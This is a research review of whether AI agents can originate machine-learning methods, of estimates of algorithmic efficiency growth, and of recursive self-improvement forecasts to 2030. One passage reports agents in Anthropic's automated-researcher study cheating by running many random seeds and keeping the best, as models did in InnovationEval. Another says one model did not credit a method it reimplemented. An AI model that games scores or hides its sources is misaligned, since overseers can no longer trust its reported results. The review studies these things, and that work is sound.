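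### When the model already knows the method

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was preparing its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch therefore couldn't use them to test whether a model can invent a method, but could use them to test whether it can implement one already in its training data.

Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the starting code. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and stopped. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of them did as well as the original.

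Fable 5.1 had a method that works and rejected it because of its own experiments. The cause may have been a bug, wrong settings, or runs too noisy to show the benefit. Researchers face the same doubt with every new idea, when nobody else has yet shown that it works. An agent that gives up this easily would discard many of its good ideas, however original.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had already seen this problem in an older model. They took five papers recognized at leading conferences in 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the earlier methods and the scoring program. GPT-5 then made three attempts at each task, with a limit of 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model use. It beat the best earlier method in only 1 of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

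The one success was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. The agent's score averaged 7% above the published method's across two measures. It did 27% better on one and 13% worse on the other, where it also did worse than the earlier method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the core idea of each missing method. With these hints it averaged 53% of the published scores, compared with 39% without them, but it still never beat the earlier methods. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan described the right method, but the part of its program meant to generate extra training data produced none. The agent scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the published method.

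Some of the failures were very basic. The agent used a tool for running experiments in parallel to start three jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another run, it kept checking a job without noticing that it had stalled.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex showed similar problems. All three models date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current models. The hint experiment is still relevant, though, because Epoch found the same difficulty in models released about a year after GPT-5.

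### New combinations of old parts

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate invention from tuning in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as the optimizer, and the result has to work in at least three settings. The rules fix the batch size and cap model size, so the agent can't win just by making the model bigger. The agent also sees the full code of at least three strong human methods.

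On each measure, the worst of these human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best method differs between measures, so the best single human method averages 42.6.

| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

An agent that resubmitted the best human method each time would have scored 42.6, so on average the agents' own methods were worse than what they started with. But in optimization and theory, where the best human method averaged 41.3, Opus 4.6 scored 50.1, GPT-5.4 scored 45.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.9. The agents could also run at most three tests per task, while the people who devised the human methods surely ran many more.

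More tests didn't solve the problem, though. On the simpler tasks, extra attempts raised the best score for a while and then stopped helping. On a harder task, the agent never reached the best human score. When Lyu and colleagues hid one of the three settings from two automated search systems, scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose as the searches ran longer, but the score on the hidden one fell. Web search and explanations from the original papers helped only a little.

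Experts who read the submissions found mostly recombinations of the human methods in the supplied code. New components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why the components should work. GPT-5's ideas in ResearchGym were even more alike. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, each of its more than 20 attempts combined small trainable add-ons with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered for earlier categories, under different names. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in the image-classifier contest, every run by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 eventually cut training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

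Agents may fail to originate new methods because they copy the examples they can see. Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its earlier NanoGPT experiments had paid too much attention to other people's entries. It cut off their internet access for the next round, but still no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Models' written proposals are also less varied than people's. In a July 2026 comparison, researchers gave language models summaries of the earlier work that had probably inspired a published paper and asked for a new idea. The models' ideas tended to bridge or combine the earlier work, while the published papers' ideas were more varied. The comparison measured only variety, and all the human ideas came from high-quality papers, so it doesn't show whether the models' ideas were worse than a typical researcher's. Combining known parts can also be very productive, and most of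 the experts' submissions in TasteVal did that.

### More freedom, worse results

One MLS-Bench experiment, which used five tasks about language-model pre-training, comes close to scaling-law research. Normally, an agent could test its method three times on a model with 345 million parameters. In this experiment, it could use the compute for the first two tests on runs at any of four model sizes, the smallest with 51 million parameters, and with any number of training tokens. With equal token counts, two runs of the 345-million-parameter model take as much compute as about 13 runs of the smallest.

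This should have helped a good experimenter, who could screen ideas on small models and save the large ones for the best candidates. Instead, the agents generally did worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and still did worse. SLDBench v2 showed the same weakness in choosing small experiments, but there the agents only had to predict the results of existing methods. Here, a bad choice of experiments could also lead them to keep the wrong new method.

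### Whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no published answer. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). The agents had six days, access to GPUs and thousands of dollars for compute. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

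The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what a publishable result requires, drifted from their instructions and didn't backtrack effectively when an approach failed. They also responded uncreatively to flaws they came across in the research design. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had the same problems in a second test. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers already had answers in mind, which may have made them less open to a different approach.

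Newer models do better but still show some of these behaviors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. When Epoch graded the models by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

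On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious handicap in research that can't be scored automatically, because an agent that can't recognise a better answer gains little from producing many.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents did much better on a well-specified problem at Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model provides. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

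score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5 because it closes half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Some of the copies' methods worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail. One, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model already groups the data.

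The agents worked in close to ideal conditions. A training run took less than two hours, a program returned the score, and the agents could submit without limit. They also had far more working time than the two researchers, who were tuning old methods instead of looking for new ones.

People supplied some of the variety too, by giving each agent a different research direction. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. The agents also cheated when they could, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best result, much as Fable 5 and Sol did in InnovationEval.

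The discoveries only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. Anthropic then took a method that had scored 0.78 with small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. It gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, so the method may still be sound. Either way, the agents had a fast and reliable score for small models, but it didn't predict what would work in production.

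### What the mathematical proofs show about depth

In autumn 2026, AI proved major open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function closely tied to the pattern of prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Because it was already among the most famous open problems in mathematics, the result can't be dismissed as a lucky success picked out afterward. It is now very hard to argue that AI lacks the depth for original work in general.

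The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports another mathematical result, in which a statistics professor at the University of Pennsylvania used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that Epoch tested, to disprove a three-decade-old conjecture about false positives. The conjecture relates to a 1995 method that limits false alarms when researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once, as in a search for genes linked to a disease. With 3,000 GPU-hours, the same model achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain.

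Agents that have deep ideas in mathematics may not have them in machine learning, though. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a model can find one by reasoning alone. No theory reliably predicts how a neural network will respond to a new training method, so even the best researchers have to try it. A model could therefore be very good at proofs but have poor intuitions about training. Models have also had much more practice at mathematics, where developers can use automatic checks to train them. The theorems therefore show that agents can have deep ideas, but not that they can yet have them about neural networks.

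### Depth or the cost of checking?

Another explanation is that agents do well when they can check a result with little compute and badly when checking takes large, noisy training runs. Lyu and colleagues make this argument about machine-learning research, which they call "verifier-limited".

A rough calculation shows how expensive checking can be. Suppose a new method improves a score by d, and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of s. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed for each method is about

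n = 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting an improvement as large as the standard deviation takes 16 runs of the new method and 16 of the old one. At 100 GPU-hours per run, the comparison would take 3,200 GPU-hours, more than each agent's whole budget in InnovationEval. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many runs.

A program can check a proof written in a formal language, and a failed proof wastes only the time spent on it, so an agent can succeed by trying a huge number of ideas even if only one is good. But when an agent judges ideas by noisy training runs, it will discard some good ones and keep some useless ones.

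Differences in how much effort checking takes would explain why the same model can disprove a conjecture but fail at post-training, and why Anthropic's agents did so well with fast scoring. They would also help explain why Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO. Depth explains that case poorly, because the model already knew the idea.

The NanoGPT speedrun is harder to explain this way because its tests take only minutes. Prime Intellect's agents still invented nothing fundamentally new, while a third of the later human records came from inventions. This is the best evidence that agents lack depth in machine learning, but people took more than a year to produce those records, and the longest agent run lasted less than nine days. ResearchGym also provided a scoring program, and GPT-5 still failed, often because it couldn't get its code to work, which neither a lack of depth nor the difficulty of checking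 results explains.

On balance, the cost of checking explains more of these results than a lack of depth does. But in most of the studies, the tasks that needed a new idea were also the ones that were expensive to check, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Better experiments would change one while holding the other fixed:

| Experiment | Expected result if depth is the barrier | Expected result if checking is the barrier |
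|---|---|---|
| Repeat InnovationEval, but give the agent a free and nearly noiseless score for every method it submits | Little improvement | Much better methods |
| Have people test every idea the agent lists, including those it would have dropped | None comes close to SDPO | At least one does, though the agent may not have chosen it |
| Ask for a method as good as a recent deep invention whose benefit shows in five-minute runs | Agents still fail | Agents often succeed |

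For the first experiment, Epoch could run each submission 20 times and report the average, without counting those runs toward the agent's compute limit. The third experiment needs an invention that isn't in the model's training data, and newer models are soon trained on such inventions. SDPO, for example, stopped being a fair test when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out.

The second experiment is probably the most informative, but it needs engineers who can get an unfamiliar method to work. If they gave up after a few negative results, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, they would record a good idea as a bad one and wrongly conclude that the agent lacked depth.

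## How fast efficiency has improved and what may be left to find

Agents that mostly tune and combine known methods will stay useful for as long as that work yields gains. Nobody can count undiscovered improvements, so estimates of how many remain usually start from the past growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. At 3x a year, a result that takes 300 chips this year would take 100 next year. Published estimates of the growth rate range from about 1.6x a year to 10x or more.

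### Estimating a yearly rate

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to calculate how fast efficiency has improved from released models. The simpler one is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Few models have both similar scores and known training compute, so the line can be wildly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

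The other way is to fit a statistical model to many releases at once. A simple version is

score = p × ln(C) + q × t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. Once the fit has given p and q, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(q/p) each year. But compute and time have risen together, so it is hard to tell which of them raised the scores. Such models also tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any moment. Ho concedes that this may have badly distorted one of his own papers. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

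A controlled experiment avoids both problems. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han) compared recipes and datasets at small scale and found a combined gain of 1.57x a year from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) cites analyses by Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach that both put the saving in FLOPs since GPT-2 at about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

Studies of released models give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate of improvement with a statistical model and by comparing individual models directly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, draws trend lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of performance with less compute than any earlier model.

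| Source | Gains covered | Basis | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | Experiment | 1.57x |
| Whitfill and Gundlach | FLOPs to train a GPT-2-level model | Contest records and older cost data | 1.6x to 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | Statistical model | 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
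| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | Direct comparison | 10x (2x to 400x) |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training | Best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| MIRI | All training, catching up with earlier models | Lines through the cheapest models | 16x to 60x |

Growth in compute explains part of the spread between estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 1.3x a year at a fixed 10^16 FLOPs, but 2.1x a year when compute grows as it did for notable models, because some innovations help more at larger scales. Ho and colleagues' total is still 6.5 times as large as the higher of these. Better data (up to 3x) and tokenizers (1.68x), which Gundlach's team left out as too uncertain, could cover most of the difference.

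They also show that the measured rate of efficiency improvement can be high even when nobody is inventing anything. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2x. Extending the first trend to 2030 would therefore amount to predicting growth in compute.

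It also matters which savings count. Training nanochat to GPT-2's level costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses how that 600-fold fall breaks down, and the guess implies very different yearly rates for the same project:

| Savings counted | Total over seven years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.3x |
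| Also better data | 40x | 1.7x |
| Also faster code | 100x | 1.9x |
| Also cheaper chips | 600x | 2.5x |

Whitfill and Gundlach agree on FLOPs, but Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707x on fixed hardware, including gains from faster code and lower-precision arithmetic, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell by a factor of about 75.

Post-training may explain much of the remaining gap between 3x and 10x. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A single tenfold gain spread over two years would multiply the annual rate by about 3.2, raising it from 3x to nearly 10x. After those two years, the rate would fall back to 3x unless another gain of similar size followed.

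Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also raises the measured rate of efficiency improvement, because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation matters most for catching up to existing models, as in MIRI's estimate, because it requires a better model to learn from.

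The lowest estimates are the best measured, but they leave out much of what AI companies now do. The estimate of 10x a year is meant to cover everything, but it is mostly a guess. Ho himself finds it hard to reconcile with the history of model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would mean about a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

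### What each rate adds up to by 2030

The table shows what each rate would compound to over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. It also shows how much compute would, by the end of 2030, match a run that takes 10^26 FLOPs at the end of 2026.

| Yearly rate | Four-year gain | Compute needed at the end of 2030, FLOPs | Equivalent number of 1% gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 6.6x | 1.5 × 10^25 | 190 |
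| 2.1x | 19x | 5 × 10^24 | 300 |
| 3x | 81x | 1.2 × 10^24 | 440 |
| 10x | 10,000x | 10^22 | 930 |

If efficiency improves 10x a year, then by the end of 2030 eight H100s running at their theoretical peak could do in about two weeks a job that takes 10^26 FLOPs at the end of 2026. At 1.6x a year, the same job would still need a large cluster. Both calculations are extrapolations, not forecasts. People often assume one of these rates when arguing about 2030 without saying which efficiency gains it includes.

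### Is the supply running down?

Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers in a field with its output and found that ideas tend to become harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites this work and says the same is likely for AI, but that it is unclear whether the slowdown has started.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines three AI breakthroughs: AlexNet (the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom), the transformer, and large language models. It finds that each raised the number of ideas the field could support, but that the field then used up those ideas faster than before. If this pattern holds, another breakthrough would bring many new gains, but they might run out quickly.

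Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun is mixed. Gains per record shrank sharply after the first 20 records, as contestants ran out of published ideas to import. METR estimates that inventing a change takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as importing one.

But after those early records, the work needed for each 1% stayed about the same. METR relates this to a standard formula from the economics of research:

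growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. A 1% gain always takes the same effort if β is 0, while the effort it takes doubles whenever efficiency doubles if β is 1. Effort was steady as the contest became about twice as fast between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that β was close to 0 over that period.

We can't learn much more than that from a single doubling. If β were 0.3, the effort needed for each 1% gain would have risen by only 23%, which could easily go undetected in METR's rough estimates of working hours. At the same β, after an 81-fold gain, each further 1% would take almost four times as much effort as at the start.

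Predictions that a field is nearly finished can also be wrong. By early 2025, the speedrun seemed finished to some observers, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes later gains. METR's classification shows that contestants mostly changed the architecture at first, then turned to attention and parallel computing, and later did more work on optimizers and kernels.

Gains sometimes come from a new area of research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Someone who had studied only pre-training before 2024 would have missed this source of gains.

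### Why past returns don't show how much is left

Suppose a field has 100 equal gains to find, and each unit of effort finds a tenth of those remaining at the start of the year. Finding ten gains every year would take one unit of effort in the first year, two in the sixth and ten in the tenth. Progress would look steady for ten years and then stop, because nothing would be left to find. Effort would grow by an average of about 29% a year, far less than the 4.1x yearly growth in training compute for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

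Good records of effort would reveal the problem, but companies don't publish them. It is also hard to say what the effort achieved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research and compute grew together, so gains that people credit to research may have come from more compute or depended on it. That would make research look more productive than it was.

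It is also possible to underestimate what remains, because a field can look exhausted until a new library, chip or idea makes another hundred small changes worth trying. The speedrun's 31-fold gain therefore shows that there was a lot to find in 2024, but we can't use it to estimate how much is left.

### Where easy gains may remain

It helps to look at each part of model development separately. The testing times below are rough, and the last column is a guess.

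| Area | Time to test a change | Will easy gains last until 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training methods | Minutes in small models, weeks or more at full scale | Small ones probably, but many may not scale |
| Training data | Hours in small models, much longer at full scale | Probably, if synthetic data works well |
| Post-training | Hours to days, often with noisy results | Probably |
| Inference | Minutes to hours | Yes, while the largest models keep improving |
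| Hardware code | Seconds to minutes | Mainly after each new chip or model design |
| Prompting and tools | Minutes to hours | Mainly after each new model |

**Pre-training methods.** Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.24x a year from better model recipes at a fixed small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of about 1.3x a year since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla. A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that this is too low. It credits Muon alone with about 2x and reports a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag across several model families, without distillation or synthetic data. Some of the HellaSwag gain may come from training text that happens to suit the test, so the result doesn't isolate the learning algorithm.

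Patel and Han add that efficiency is a poor measure of what model research has achieved, because much of that research has made larger runs possible by preventing numerical failures or fitting the work into memory. These improvements hardly show up in a small model, which would run without them. An agent could therefore keep finding small efficiency gains in five-minute tests while contributing little to the problems that matter most in a very large run.

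**Training data.** Better data brought a larger measured gain, 1.51x a year. The two gains overlap, because changing both together gave only about 15x over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44x. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* discusses Beren Millidge's argument that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

This looks like good work for agents. Patel and Han quote the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that automated researchers could test many such improvements simply by training on different data and comparing the results. But most of the datasets in their study are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering the same pages are limited. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test how well it works.

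Models could also learn more from each example. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that they have become much better at this and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. There may be room for progress, at least in small models, because ScatterAI's *NanoGPT Researchers Achieve 10x Data Efficiency Gain* (2026) reports that the NanoGPT Slowrun project reached the same quality with a tenth of the training tokens by allowing unlimited compute. Few people had a reason to look for such methods while data was plentiful.

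**Post-training.** According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. This improvement reflects both better methods and extra compute, and nobody outside the company can separate the two. The only yearly estimate in Ho's review is an informal 3x from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

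Post-training may therefore have had the largest recent gains, but it has the worst public measurements. Easy gains are more likely to remain there than in pre-training because the field is younger. However, noisy results can hide these gains, as when Fable 5.1 rejected SDPO after a few failed runs.

**Inference.** *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls by 5x to 10x a year. It attributes about 3x a year to better algorithms, after limiting the data to open models to exclude the effect of competition and adjusting for falling hardware prices. This figure is for running models, so it doesn't confirm the 3x estimate for training, although people often quote the two together.

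*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3x to distillation, which is plausible but unmeasured. If it is right, companies can repeat the gain whenever they train a better large model, and the process is routine enough for agents to do much of it. The gain would shrink if the largest models stopped improving.

Agents have had some of their clearest successes in speeding up the code that runs on chips, including AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, but these gains are limited. If a training run uses 40% of a chip's peak speed, better code can make it at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chip with the same number format. Storing numbers with fewer bits saves more, but each number still needs at least one bit.

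Much of this work also just prevents losses. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then returns to 60%. That recovery makes training 1.5 times as fast, but each chip is only as productive as it was at the start. Every new generation of chips creates more of this work, so agents could keep doing it through 2030 without adding much to long-run efficiency.

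**Prompting and tools.** In rough 2023 calculations included in Ho's review, a single improvement made after pre-training typically helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Prompts and tools are easy to change, so agents can try many variations. The gains may not last. Epoch AI notes that many systems of cooperating agents rely on elaborate prompts, and expects developers to train models to work together instead. A clever prompt would then no longer be an advantage, and the next model would have new weaknesses to work around.

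### Limits on what remains

The loss formula with the published coefficients predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats for Chinchilla, only 0.25 above the formula's floor. The floor limits how well a model can predict text like Chinchilla's training data, but a better method could still reach 1.94 with far less compute. A small fall in loss may also greatly improve what a model can do.

The best-known ceiling on efficiency is a rough guess. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOPs, and assumes that GPT-6, which didn't exist then, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, people learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6 would. Forethought multiplies this by another 10^4 to 10^10, because brains could have better training data and better algorithms, and settles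 on about 10^12 in total. Reaching that ceiling would take 25 years at 3x a year, and none of the rates in the table would reach it by 2030. But the estimate is of what is physically possible, and people or agents may be unable to find most of those gains.

Data could become a limit much sooner. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples, which brings it closer to the best human work. To go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than people can provide, which takes more thought and more compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. It also acknowledges that data in some areas is already near the human level, so the effect may be small if progress there hasn't slowed.

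Experimental compute is the limit most closely tied to scaling laws. Forethought considers the possibility that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. A rate of 3x a year would then fall to about 1.7x, and the four-year gain would be 9x instead of 81x. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around a compute shortage, including cheaper experiments, methods that depend less on compute, and ideas that need no experiments. Another is to extrapolate better from small runs, which agents did only unreliably in SLDBench v2.

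## Forecasts to 2030 and what drives them

The yearly rates of efficiency improvement mostly come from periods when people did nearly all the research. If agents can supply judgement as well as labour, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a forecast based on a fixed rate would greatly underestimate progress. If they can supply only labour, quick experiments may bring a burst of gains that ends once the remaining work needs people.

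### When each gain raises the agent's reach

In the basic apple-picking model, an agent's height stays the same until developers release a better agent. Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the gains themselves make the next agent taller:

next height = β × (gains found so far − minimum)

The minimum is the progress people had to make before the first useful agent was possible, and β is the extra height that each further gain brings. With agents working alone, growth sustains itself if

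f × β > 1

where f is the density of gains around the agent's current height.

Suppose f is 1 and a new agent is 0.1 taller than the last, so it finds another 0.1 of the gains. If β is 1.5, the next agent will be 0.15 taller, and the one after that another 0.225. If β is 0.8, the next two steps will be 0.08 and 0.064, and all the steps, including the first, will never total more than 0.5.

The density can vary with height, so agents could climb quickly through a dense layer of small improvements and then stall at a sparse layer above it. Earlier human work also makes the climb harder. If people have already found half of what lies above the agent, each step up brings only half as much under the model's equation for total gains, and even a β of 1.5 is too low.

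In this version, every gain adds the same height whatever its kind, so it assumes that skill at quick tasks carries over to harder ones. A faster kernel makes the next agent cheaper to train, but it helps that agent find deeper ideas only if the developer can turn the savings into a more capable model. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't use it to predict dates.

### How strong the feedback has to be

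*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and eight other economists, checks the same feedback loop against data. It examines when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

The paper measures each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. There are three links:

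1. How much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort. The economists set this at 1, because they estimate that both have been tripling every year.
2. How much research effort rises when AI models improve. Research effort here combines the work of people and AI with the compute for experiments.
3. How much AI models improve when algorithms become more efficient. The estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

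Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1. The first and third multiply to 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154. This means a model that scores one ECI point higher has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

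The economists' rough estimate is about 0.09. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high. Faster engineers also raise total research effort by less than their own speed-up, because experiments need compute too.

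An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the elasticity over those points would be about 0.17, above the threshold. The economists expect the elasticity to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In this model, feedback could more than double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining. At 0.09, which is below the threshold, one extra point of capability eventually leads to another 0.59 points, which lead to 0.34 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first.

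The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of efficiency improvement. This table changes that rate and keeps the paper's other values:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.36 |
| 2.1x | 0.23 |
| 3x | 0.15 |
| 10x | 0.07 |

The estimate of 0.09 would already be enough if efficiency grew 10x a year, but would be only a quarter of what the loop needs if it grew 1.6x. The growth of research effort matters just as much, and it may have risen sharply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would double to 0.31.

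In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why an acceleration could stop

The economists also describe growth spurts, which happen when AI improves only some of the processes that progress depends on. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. However much agents improve that process, training as a whole can't become more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

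AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, according to a Google DeepMind announcement that METR quotes in *How much has discovery accelerated?*.

Long-horizon judgement could limit research in a similar way. Agents might make tuning and coding almost effortless while choosing large experiments remained as slow as before. The economists distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, and suggest that agents could keep improving benchmark scores without making the breakthroughs that broader abilities need.

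The paper bases its estimate of 0.09 on how much engineers say AI helps them, so the estimate includes better judgement only if they have already noticed it. The calibration doesn't assume that skill at quick, scored tasks carries over to judgement, and the paper leaves research taste to future work.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, includes research taste in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages. First, AI takes over all of a company's coding. Next, its research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Finally, automated research drives progress towards superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the typical professional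 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but this helps less as the company runs short of chips. With better research taste, the company learns more from each experiment, so progress can speed up even if the number of chips stays the same.

This makes a "taste-only singularity" possible, in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last, purely because taste improves. For this to happen, taste must improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling makes the next one take 1.5 times as much research effort. If taste also doubles each time, each doubling takes 0.75 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 9 months and less than 7 months. If taste improves by only a fifth each time, the next two doublings take 15 and about 19 months.

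The AI Futures Model makes research taste depend on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. This assumes that AI gets better at choosing both research directions and experiments as training improves. Before TasteVal, forecasters had to guess how quickly this happens.

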